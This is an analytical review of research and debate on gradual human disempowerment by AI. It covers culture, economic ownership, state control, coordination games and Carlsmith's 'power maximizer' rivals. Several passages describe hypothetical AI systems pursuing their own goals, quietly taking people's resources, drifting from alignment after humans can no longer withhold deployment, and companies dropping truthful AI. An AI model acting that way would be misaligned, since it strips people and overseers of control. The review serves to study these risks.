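Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas, habits and stories that compete to spread. Until now, all of them have needed people to carry them. Useful ones, such as recipes and money, often spread because the communities that adopted them did well. Harmful ones could spread too, but any that ruined their followers would eventually die out. The Shakers, for example, an American religious sect that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today.

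An idea that passes from machine to machine doesn't need people to spread it. AI systems already write songs and stories and help decide who reads or hears them. If they also become a large part of the audience, what spreads will depend partly on how easily machines can process and repeat it. Material made for people could also become more harmful, because AI can test many versions of a story or slogan and keep whichever best exploits human weaknesses. Societies took decades to become wary of spam and online propaganda, and they may have less time to learn to recognize new forms of manipulation.

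People exercise explicit control through votes and purchases, which express what they want. If AI helps to form those wants, people can go on choosing freely without controlling the outcome. It is hard to say when influence becomes control, since culture has always shaped what people want. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this, but think we can still ask whether a cultural pattern is good for the people who live with it.

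A small example comes from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes took on a moody and hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported them, and the reports ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1, then took on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. So a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. But this one still depended on people, who spread it because they found it fascinating, and companies now usually modify their chatbots to suppress it.

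### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and public opinion can run in either direction, so the state may not restrain the economy, and public opinion may not restrain the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway governments and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could do the same, and friendlier laws and opinions would then let it replace more of them.

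Some remedies also shift the problem from the economy to the state. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages. But people then rely for their living on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

Feedback of this kind doesn't have to end in total loss. Suppose people lose one unit of influence over the economy and then lose a further *k* units through politics and culture as a result, then *k*², and so on. If *k* is 0.5, the total loss is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 units. If *k* is 0.9, the total is 10. The losses continue until nothing is left only if *k* is 1 or more. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loop convincingly but do not estimate its strength, and a public backlash could weaken it. If a backlash reduced *k* from 1.1 to 0.8, the total loss would stop at 5 units.

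Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, does put numbers on a loop, this time inside government. AI systems that compete for attention promote dramatic events over slow problems. Governments respond by moving money and experts from prevention to emergencies, and human deliberation starts to look like a delay. They hand more decisions to AI, their own staff lose the skill to question it, and the values that the systems started with become hard to change. Sahoo measures people's capacity to challenge AI's recommendations as *C*, which changes from one year to the next according to

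*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ(1 − δ*D*ₜ − α*u*ₜ).

Here *D* is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, and *u* is 1 if people's capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If AI makes every decision, capacity falls by 17% a year, to 6% of its original level after 15 years and 2% after 20. Sahoo estimates that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years with other values of δ and α.

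All these values lead to the same end because nothing in the equation can make capacity rise, yet Sahoo treats the agreement as a sign of robustness. If a government trained enough new staff each year to restore 5% of the original capacity, capacity would settle at about 29% of its original level instead of falling to zero. Whether that would be enough depends on the point of no return, for which Sahoo gives no figure.

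The historical evidence is weak as well. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and calls this a drop from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages cannot be right, since the federal government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007. AI also wasn't setting the budget in those years. At most, the figures suggest that governments neglect prevention after a crisis. Sahoo's proposals, which include protected budgets for long-term work and compulsory human deliberation on major decisions, would be reasonable responses to that problem even if the model is wrong.

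### From comfort to ruin

Under relative disempowerment, all this could feel like progress. Crime might fall, public services might improve, and people might have more art and entertainment than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare human culture in such a world to the Indigenous cultures of North America today, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but have little influence on the states around them.

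Absolute disempowerment could follow if machines outbid people for land and energy, or if firms stopped maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects a long comfortable period first, with cheap goods and luxury apartments. Once growth had made some basic resource scarce again, giving a family an acre of land might seem scandalously wasteful, because the same resources could run millions of digital minds. But he called this one of the less clear parts of his account, and said people could plausibly keep receiving a small share of the economy's income forever.

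Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, is less willing to separate comfortable unemployment from extinction. People get what they want by earning wages, but also by investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. Grace finds it implausible that AI would make people unemployable but leave them good at the rest. If AI agents have goals of their own, they could therefore take people's resources without a war, in "a trillion small familiar ways".

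Grace accepts that losing jobs alone would probably not lead to extinction, and that AI which cared about people could leave them unemployed but safe. Grace's argument therefore depends on AI agents having their own goals. If they didn't, being bad at political strategy would matter much less, since people could have AI strategists working for them. Kulveit and colleagues don't need to assume that AI agents have their own goals, because they think institutions could drift away from human interests even if every AI followed its instructions.

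### Whether people would put up with it

In all these accounts, people resist surprisingly little. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress and include feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that improves them, such as strikes, new laws and revolts. In the arithmetic above, this means ignoring everything that could lower *k*.

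Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A widespread belief that AI is about to make people irrelevant could instead provoke a reaction that prevents it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development, which could happen before the technology itself reaches any threshold. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers very differently.

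This is a serious objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, though it is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss regulation and public resistance. They expect both to help only temporarily, because countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind those that didn't.

Jedlička's prediction that people would resist has more historical support than the idea that they would succeed. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, but industry mechanised anyway. Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had only a brief direct impact, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval.

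The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 was more successful, winning limits on how studios could use AI. The writers had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. Resistance is therefore most likely to work while AI still depends on people, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see.

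## Whether ownership, law and human-controlled institutions could persist

Many people have power over organisations that don't need their work, unlike the Hollywood writers, who could bargain because the studios needed their scripts. A retired teacher does no work for the companies in her pension fund, but she shares in their profits, votes for the government that taxes and regulates them, and can sue them if they pollute her well. The main objection to the idea that obsolescence is an equilibrium is that people might keep powers like these after AI had taken over all necessary work. They could then still decide a great deal and would not be obsolete.

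Game theory gives the objection some support, because law and property can be equilibria too. A bailiff carries out a court order partly because the police would deal with a bailiff who refused, and each police officer expects the others to do their jobs. Nobody gains by being the only one to ignore the rules, and this can hold even if none of them needs the retired teacher's work. A world of idle but powerful human owners might therefore be as stable as one in which people had lost everything.

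Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, made this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025. Several of the paper's authors replied to the notes. Davidson accepts that AI could concentrate power in a few hands, but doubts that everyone, even heads of government and the owners of AI companies, would lose power if AI did what its developers wanted. He can imagine this happening, but guesses that it is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

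### Whether owners could keep their share

Davidson argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs earn wages, competition between workers that anyone can copy might push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people.

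Jan Kulveit replied that it is hard to invest in a whole economy while technology is transforming it. Davidson answered that people wouldn't have to rely on index funds, since AI could look for good investments for them, as venture capitalists do for their clients. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Another commenter objected that AIs would face the same barriers. The co-author suggested that a few AIs inside the most successful companies could get around them and multiply quickly. But people with access to those companies would have AI helpers that could do the same. The barriers are therefore a good reason to expect wealth to concentrate among a few people, but they don't give much reason to think humans would lose it altogether.

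*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), by Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, uses history to argue against relying on ownership. Landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Millidge thinks this happened partly because the most valuable capital changed from land to factories, which landowners didn't understand. They couldn't buy a share of everything, because most of the growth came from new firms, many of which funded themselves from profits and sold few shares to outsiders. They also couldn't charge an industrialist the full value of a site, because only the industrialist knew how productive the factory would be. Even investors who choose well have limited control, because managers know far more about a company than its shareholders.

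These losses compound. If people lose 1% of their share of the economy to AIs in each round of growth, their share halves in 69 rounds. If they lose half of it each round, which Millidge thinks is closer to the historical record, less than 1% of the original share is left after seven. But people can lose share without getting poorer if the economy grows fast enough. If it doubled every round, owners who lost 1% of their share would still be almost twice as rich each time, and those who lost half would stay as rich as before. Millidge accepts this and thinks people could live in great abundance while their share shrank towards zero.

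Governments could also counter the leak by transferring wealth from AIs to people. If they transferred 4% of AIs' wealth in each round and the leak was 1%, people's share would settle at 80%.

The aristocrats are a less discouraging example than they first appear. Commenters on Millidge's essay observed that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, though others replied that we notice the families that survived and forget the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Duvenaud told Wiblin that, as he understood it, English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. According to a Macmillan history textbook, however, industrialisation did individual British landowners little material harm. Around 1850, a few thousand families still owned more than half of Britain's farmland, and landowners dominated Parliament for most of the nineteenth century. Their worst losses came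 later, when cheap American grain brought down rents and governments began to tax large estates heavily.

The analogy also depends on AIs being able to accumulate wealth, as the industrialists did. In a comment on Barnett's essay *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy*, one reader argues that aristocrats lost their share because other people earned money and kept it. An AI that belongs to somebody and has no bank account can't do that. A reply to Millidge goes further, arguing that if AI reliably served its owners, people would be like an aristocracy whose share of the capital came with an equal share of the industrialists and workers, all devoted to making it richer.

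Millidge's argument is therefore strongest if AIs can own property and act for themselves. A small difference in skill would then matter. In a forum discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Ian Turner suggested that AIs might earn higher returns than people and eventually own everything. The faster side would come to own nearly everything, as with the two communities that grew at 2% and 3% a year, and in an economy run by machines this might not take centuries. If people start with 99% of all wealth and earn 50% a year while AIs earn 60%, the two sides hold equal wealth after 71 years.

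Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the opposite case, in which everyone has an equally good AI adviser and earns the same return, so the distribution of wealth hardly changes. The poorest half of the world's people would still own only about 2% of its wealth. If the economy grew a hundredfold, their share would be worth about twice as much as all the world's wealth today, but they would have no more influence over the other 98% than they have now.

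### Who would enforce property rights

Ownership is of little use unless somebody will enforce it. Kulveit argued that property feels secure in Britain and America only because the state protects it, and that any plan to tax AI also depends on the state. Davidson asked why this would be truer in future than it is now. Kulveit replied that theft does more harm to people who can't earn. A pensioner who loses her pension might starve, while a worker who loses her savings still has her wages.

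In the same January 2025 discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Matthew Barnett argued instead that people could live on land, businesses and investments after AI came to dominate the economy, just as retirees live comfortably without working. He added that the law already protects each person, even though the rest of society combined is far stronger. Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat.

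Turner's comparison leaves out that people will write the first laws that apply to AI, while dolphins never had a say in ours. Most people support laws that protect weak individuals partly because they are weak themselves, and AIs might support property law for a similar reason if each expected newer models to outclass it. But Barnett's comparison leaves out that AIs could agree to respect one another's property and ignore ours. American courts in the nineteenth century upheld settlers' titles to land, yet the Supreme Court ruled in 1823 that Native Americans had only a right to occupy theirs and could not sell it to private buyers.

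Barnett also doesn't argue that humans would keep their authority. In *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy*, he accepts that humanity's influence might eventually become very small, and thinks this could be a good outcome if it happened peacefully, because sophisticated AIs may deserve freedom as much as human children do. The pensioners he compares humans to live comfortably but don't run the country. If he is right, people could avoid absolute disempowerment and still become obsolete.

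The same is true of the more detailed economic case in Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, which predicts that wages will collapse while most people become much better off, because they will have income from other sources. (The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so its authors had an interest in the conclusion.)

Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the interest. People's incomes would then depend less on yearly political decisions. Alaska has done something similar by putting part of its oil revenue into a fund that has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and Alaska's supreme court upheld his decision. A government would find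 it harder to take money from individual accounts than from a shared fund, but the legislature could still change the rules for those accounts.

People might also stop defending one another's rights. Duvenaud told Wiblin that when people create their own wealth, a neighbour's success does them no harm. If everyone lived on a fixed amount of public money, each person's gain would be someone else's loss, and people would have a reason to argue that other ways of life deserved less. Duvenaud granted that they could instead join together to demand more for everyone. Pensioners today, for example, campaign for higher pensions far more than for cuts to each other's.

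Duvenaud, who has heard many proposals, wrote in his *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests survive AGI. The workshop was a 2025 meeting of researchers from AI, economics, law and political science. He thought the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". This is an informed opinion about the field, but it doesn't show that property rights would fail, and Duvenaud himself says it isn't obvious that we are doomed.

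### Whom a government's AI would obey

Someone has to command the officials, human or artificial, who enforce the law. Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose power if their AI worked as intended. They would want truthful advice, and their AI would warn them if they were about to lose power.

Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how large organisations work. The person at the top of a state or corporation often serves it more than they control it, and the institution's AI would likewise serve its interests. He thinks that if an American government AI serves the state in general, no particular human has real power over it, and officials end up approving whatever it proposes. If it instead serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

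Davidson asked why office-holders wouldn't notice that the AI was serving something other than them and change its goals. Davidson also asked why an AI that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, which include protecting its people.

Kulveit's two possibilities leave out a third, in which an AI is instructed to behave as civil servants are supposed to. It would obey a minister's lawful orders, refuse unlawful ones, and follow the new minister after an election. No individual would control it completely, but voters, legislators and judges together would. Kulveit could reply that civil servants often steer their ministers, and that an AI would do so more skilfully. The test would be whether the AI carried out a lawful policy it had advised against. A government could try this on small matters long before it gave AI control of the police.

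### Kings who kept their titles

Kulveit used the British monarchy to show that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what those taxes were and could spend the money. The office still collects taxes in the king's name, but he now controls almost none of the money. People might likewise become the nominal owners of an economy they no longer direct.

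A commenter on Davidson's notes objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II also defied it and was deposed, and after the French executed Louis XVI, British monarchs had good reason to give up power peacefully. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of a few countries followed by the peaceful surrender of others, which would be much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

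The commenter is right about the seventeenth century, but later history fits Kulveit's account better. No monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since Queen Anne in 1708, though no law ever abolished the power to refuse. It lapsed because nobody used it, and a king who tried to use it today would cause a constitutional crisis. So authority can fade through disuse, at least after an earlier fight has settled which side would win.

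The example of the monarchy is less useful for predicting who would gain from such a change. Parliament could resist Charles I because it could raise an army and controlled taxes that he needed. Both sides were humans with their own ambitions. An AI without such ambitions would have no reason to take its owner's place, though a company or ministry that used it might.

### Why good institutions might not keep one another good

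One of Kulveit and colleagues' six claims is that trouble in the economy, the state or culture makes the other two worse. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that Davidson had considered the three in isolation. Davidson replied that feedback should also work in people's favour. He argued that these systems start out serving people reasonably well, and asked why rich humans wouldn't keep control of culture and the state and use both to protect their wealth.

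The co-author thought it could easily go the other way but didn't say what would decide the matter. It may depend on the size of the first shock. If people's influence recovered whenever it was above 40% of today's level and declined further whenever it was below, the same feedback would reverse a loss of 30% but turn a loss of 70% into a total loss. If AI suddenly removed the value of human work, the systems' good start, which Davidson points to, might offer little protection. If the change took 50 years, people would have many chances to repair the damage.

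Money may protect people least in the area of culture. Davidson expects humans to dominate cultural demand as long as they have most of the money, and to imitate those who are visibly flourishing. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. He thinks anonymous social media accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan who have almost no money, have influenced Elon Musk's views. Davidson replied that humans will own the AIs that produce culture.

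Another commenter gave a better reason for hope, which is that AGI would make talent cheap. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire, who attacked its privileges, because no writer on the aristocrats' side was as witty. After AGI, even if defenders of human authority paid for only 1% of all content, theirs might be about as engaging as the other 99%, and people would be free to prefer it. This argument assumes that audiences would see both kinds, which depends on who runs the systems that choose what to show them.

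Davidson conceded that ordinary competition could push culture towards handing control to AI even if people stayed rich. He also wrote a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. In it, people grow used to AIs that pursue their own projects, and companies stop offering truthful AI because it makes them look bad. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

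### When rivals would hold back

Much of Davidson's optimism rests on the small number of people who would have to cooperate. He thinks they are very likely to be in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, one that the same players face repeatedly, and that this allows a stable cooperative outcome. This report has added the calculations that follow, which repeat the earlier game between two firms. Each firm gets 3 a round if both keep people in charge and 2 if both hand over to AI. A firm that hands over alone gets 4.

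Each firm keeps people in charge until the other hands over, and then hands over for good. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a firm gives to the next round compared with the present one. Lasting restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). Handing over first brings 4 now and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

δ ≥ 1/2.

A firm that cares about next year at least half as much as this year (a discount factor, δ, of at least 0.5) will therefore hold back without any regulator. δ includes the risk that the firm won't survive until next year. If a firm gives next year 90% of the weight of this one but has a 50% chance of going bankrupt first, its δ is 0.45, so it hands over.

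Moving first may matter more in AI than in most industries. Suppose that the first firm to hand over has a probability *q* of gaining a permanent lead, so that it gets 4 in every later round. Otherwise its payoff falls to 2 as before. The condition becomes

δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − *q*)).

When *q* is 0.25, the threshold rises to 0.67. When *q* is 0.5, no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile, because the firm's expected payoff in later rounds is 3 with or without restraint, and it gains an extra 1 immediately by abandoning it.

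Slow detection also makes restraint harder. If the rival takes *k* rounds to notice, δᵏ replaces δ in both conditions. The table shows how patient the firms would have to be.

| Rounds until the rival notices | No chance of a permanent lead | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Impossible |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | Impossible |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | Impossible |

Even where restraint is an equilibrium, immediate handover is too, because a firm that expects its rival to hand over does best to do the same. The firms still need a way to settle on the better outcome. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* warned Davidson that this involves bargaining, with no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperation.

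The same co-author doubted that leaders would be patient enough. Some might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting their AI take over afterwards, and others would then have to make similar deals to keep up. Someone who discounts the future by 5% a year gives a loss 100 years away less than 1% of the weight of the same loss today. Leaders who expected medicine to keep them alive for centuries might be less willing to make such a deal.

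At the 2025 workshop, according to Duvenaud's summary, Morgan MacInnes drew on work with Allan Dafoe to argue that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, replied that with only two states, there is an equilibrium in which both maintain their citizens' welfare.

The number of rivals also matters in the firms' game. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being patient enough to hold back, the chance that two rivals both do so is 81%. With 20 rivals, as in Davidson's scenario, the chance that all of them hold back is 12%.

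### Two treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union were patient enough to keep some agreements but not others. In 1963 they and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None of the three carried out such a test in the following six decades, although the Cold War continued for almost half of that time. Each could detect the others' atmospheric tests because the explosions released radioactive material that aircraft and ground stations picked up. They also gave up fairly little by complying, since underground tests remained legal. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

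The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had the same three governments as its main sponsors but no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, later said that he and his colleagues hadn't believed the Americans had given up their own weapons, and without inspections the United States had no way to prove that it had.

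Agreements to keep people in charge of AI would be closer to the second treaty. Rivals could probably check a limit on computing power, because large data centres are easy to find, but it would be much harder to check whether the person who signs a decision really made it. Davidson describes a related obstacle in his scenario. Two countries' AIs could verify each other only by inspecting code and training data, but each country would refuse to admit an AI that had not itself been inspected, for fear that it would pass on what it learned.

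Governments could start with decisions that leave public evidence. A court can require a judge to explain a ruling in person and answer questions about it. Inspectors could occasionally give an official a faulty recommendation and see whether he rejects it. These checks would take time, and a rival that skipped them would gain an advantage, so they would work best if a few large powers adopted them together.

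These rules would also have to survive changes of government. The United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, and a later president withdrew from it in 2002 with six months' notice. In the one-round game between two firms, a penalty of 1.5 was enough to stop both from handing over. If the firms think there is an even chance that the next government will cancel the penalty before they have to pay it, the expected penalty falls to 0.75 and both hand over. Constitutional rules are harder to cancel. Alaska's constitution requires the state to keep the principal of its oil fund invested, though only ordinary law protected the dividend. The fund has survived every governor since 1976.

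## Whether human values can direct machines once human work is not needed

People who kept legal control of their machines could still see their share of the world shrink if machines that served other goals competed better. Similarly, Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's oil fund but can't make the fund grow faster than other funds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem in a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, asking whether people who care about more than power must lose to those who don't.

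### Who works and who decides

Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children at night, the guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Many workers today fill all three roles, because they work for their own benefit and decide for themselves what that is.

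Carlsmith thinks biological humans won't be able to compete as workers in the long run. Keeping human labour economically important would require restricting competition on a massive scale, and he doubts that this is the right path. But human values might still direct the work. He examines a scenario in which everyone has an AI that earns money and fights wars on their behalf, then gives them the proceeds to spend. These owners would not be obsolete, even though their labour would be unnecessary. Davidson expects much the same for leaders whose AI works as intended.

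Carlsmith finds this picture strange in many ways, and it takes alignment for granted. Training an AI to pursue something good may be harder than training it to pursue something easy to measure, such as clicks, so anyone who wants the good would have to do extra work. He supposes that engineers have removed this difficulty and asks whether good values would still be a disadvantage because of what they require. He thinks this is the cleanest way to express the worry that Kulveit and colleagues raised.

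### Races that nobody wants

Some competition leaves every party worse off than an available alternative would. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out an extreme case in which colonists spread from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches probes to settle new stars. Colonies have different values and act independently. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first to land gets it.

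Suppose a colony has resources *R* to spend on probes, each probe costs *C*, and *A* probes must set out for one to arrive. The colony then founds, on average,

*G* = *R*/(*CA*)

new colonies. If *G* were above 1 at the frontier, some colonists could give up part of that growth to travel faster, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. So the colonists who end up there are those who travel as fast as they can while only just replacing themselves. A colony that launches a million probes gets one successor. Hanson also calculates that a trillion ordinary probes are worth no more than a million that penetrate twice as far. If one in a trillion survives the journey, doubling its penetration has the same effect as halving the distance, and one in a million survives.

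Carlsmith treats this race as one that all the racers would like to slow down. A small example shows why. Two civilisations divide 100 stars. Settling slowly uses up a tenth of each star's resources, and settling fast uses up half. If only one civilisation settles fast, it gets every star. The table shows the resources each has left, with the row civilisation first.

| | Rival settles slowly | Rival settles fast |
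|---|---|---|
| **Settles slowly** | 45, 45 | 0, 50 |
| **Settles fast** | 50, 0 | 25, 25 |

Both settle fast and keep 25 each, although they could have kept 45. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and an enforceable agreement would solve it. Carlsmith is optimistic about such cases because everybody wants the agreement and because better technology may make promises more credible.

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* is less sure, and suspects much depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. If local governments in an arms race all had excellent AI diplomats, the diplomats might end the race. They might also compete to be the first to commit to a demand, or reject a power-sharing deal because they feared it was complex enough to hide a trap.

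The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, calls these situations multipolar traps. Competitors gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value, until all of them have sacrificed it and none is ahead. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination have so far kept this from happening completely, but Alexander argues that technology will weaken all three. His claim about coordination contradicts Carlsmith's, and neither holds for every technology, since satellites made it easier to count missile silos and widely available encryption makes it easier to hide a conspiracy.

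*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that niceness could triumph if they were only 95% selfish. In the game between two firms, 5% concern for the other side is not enough. If each owner values the rival's payoff at 5% of their own, handing over alone is worth 4.05 to an owner and mutual restraint 3.15, so both still hand over. They would have to value it at 50% to hold back. But 5% can be enough when handing over harms many people. If an owner loses 1 by holding back and saves a hundred employees 0.3 each, the owner values their gain at 1.5 and holds back. But owners who feel no such concern then end up 1 unit richer.

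### Rivals with nothing to lose

Solving the traps would be enough if good values are no disadvantage in competition. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher writing as paulfchristiano (2019), gave that condition a name in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Someone whose goal is happy people and an AI whose goal is paper clips can save, invest and defend themselves in the same way. They differ only in what they ultimately do with their resources, so each can copy whatever works for the other.

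In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that an AI which defers to its owner will also defer to the owner's mistakes, and will lose to an AI that plans without such interference. Christiano answered that the owner needn't choose the strategy. The owner could tell the AI to acquire influence in whatever way works best, for the owner to use later. That may work, but the owner would have to trust an AI whose plans he couldn't follow.

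Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. His main counterexample is an agent that wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible, which he first called a "locust" and later, less pejoratively, a "power maximizer". Suppose that burning an entire galaxy gets ships to the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something, even making paper clips, would think the gain far too small, but a power maximizer loses nothing it cares about. Its rivals can copy the strategy only by destroying what they were competing for, and they can't negotiate a slower race because the power maximizer doesn't want one.

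Hanson is right about an agreement to slow down, but the two sides could still agree on a border. In the race for 100 stars, an expander that cares only about how many stars it burns gets 50 by racing. It would do better with a border that gave it 60, and the other civilisation, settling its 40 stars slowly, would keep 36 instead of 25. Both sides would gain only if they could enforce the border, which Hanson rules out by assuming that nobody can enforce claims to empty stars.

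So a lot depends on whether space favours defenders. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that it does, because attackers have to bring everything across enormous distances, and estimated that ignoring expanders altogether would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith was wary of such confidence, and nobody has any experience of conflict in space.

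A civilisation with other aims could also make up for much of its disadvantage by expanding at nearly full speed first and only later using the most distant stars for what it values. Its probes would need instructions for the second stage, but these would weigh almost nothing. If they slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind over a journey of ten billion light years. The race would eventually end because the expansion of the universe puts sufficiently distant galaxies out of reach. The civilisation would still lose the resources it burned while expanding.

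Selection also needs many generations, and *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists go through many only because they make short hops. An advantage of 2% per generation compounds to a factor of about 400 million over a thousand generations, but only 1.1 over five. Selection would therefore have little effect on probes that crossed between galaxies in a few long jumps. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) argued that the result also depends on politics, because which "personalities" prevail among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

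### Scruples, dependants and drift

A rival that lacks our values may also have more familiar advantages, such as a willingness to lie, steal or torture. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of extortion. A group that values human lives can't credibly threaten to destroy many of them, so better technology for extortion mostly helps groups that don't. Scruples have advantages too, since people prefer to trade with partners who won't cheat them, and free societies have done well against dictatorships. But Carlsmith observes that about a century of evidence covers only a small sample of possible political systems.

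People are also fragile, and an AI that looks after them has to pay for food, clean air and hospitals. This cost might be small. If the economy were a thousand times its present size, giving everyone today's average living standard would take 0.1% of output. An AI that could grow at 10% a year by reinvesting everything would grow at 9.99% if it spent 0.1% of its output on people. After a thousand years, it would still be 91% as rich as a rival that spent nothing on them.

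The cost of supporting humans could fall unevenly on AIs, however. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats care for humans as a public good among AIs. If several AIs care about people, each would like the others to pay, and an AI contributes only after every AI that cares more has given all it has. Suppose there are ten equally rich AIs and the one that cares most pays the whole 0.1% of total output. This takes 1% of its own output, so it grows at 9.9% a year instead of 10%. After a thousand years it would be only 40% as rich as each of the others and would have lost influence to them.

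Money also can't protect the fragile from every danger. The *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author imagines monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city, with human advocates working for them. The advocates are sincere and capable, but they can't pursue wealth as single-mindedly as other humans do. Developers keep bidding for the forest and governments keep taxing it, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell and then go broke paying rent. The monkeys need the same land as everyone else, and a 0.1% share of output might not buy it.

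Some agents may not mind if their successors want different things, so they save the resources that others use to check that each new generation of AI still has the right goals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models what happens after "decoupling", when people can no longer penalise AIs by refusing to deploy them. Selection then favours whichever type grows fastest under the policies people still have. Earlier control can change how many AIs are aligned at decoupling, but not which type selection favours afterwards. If self-directed AIs grow 1% faster per generation and start as a tenth of the population at decoupling, they make up half of it after 221 generations. If careful screening has cut their starting share to one in a hundred, they reach half after 462 generations.

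The model also allows two ways to avoid this outcome. First, the fastest-growing type may not exist, and selection can't create it unless something introduces new types. Second, people can make alignment an advantage by rewarding the AIs that serve them and withholding help from the rest. If they can identify the aligned AIs before decoupling, selection favours alignment from then on. Otherwise, the aligned share shrinks until people can identify them, and has to recover from that lower level. I find this more useful than most advice on the subject, because it implies that methods for recognising alignment are most valuable while people can still refuse to deploy a machine.

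Carlsmith admits that he chose rival value systems to suit his argument. A single value system that beats ours would be enough to refute the strategy-stealing assumption, but real competition may never produce one. He still sees pressure toward such values, because an agent that comes to love power for its own sake may gain a small advantage over agents that only find it useful.

### The cost of restraining competition

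If a rival has a built-in advantage, somebody must stop that rival from arising or growing. Carlsmith lists ways to do this, including a ban on creating agents that want only to expand, and enforced limits on space settlement, reproduction, economic growth or military power. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

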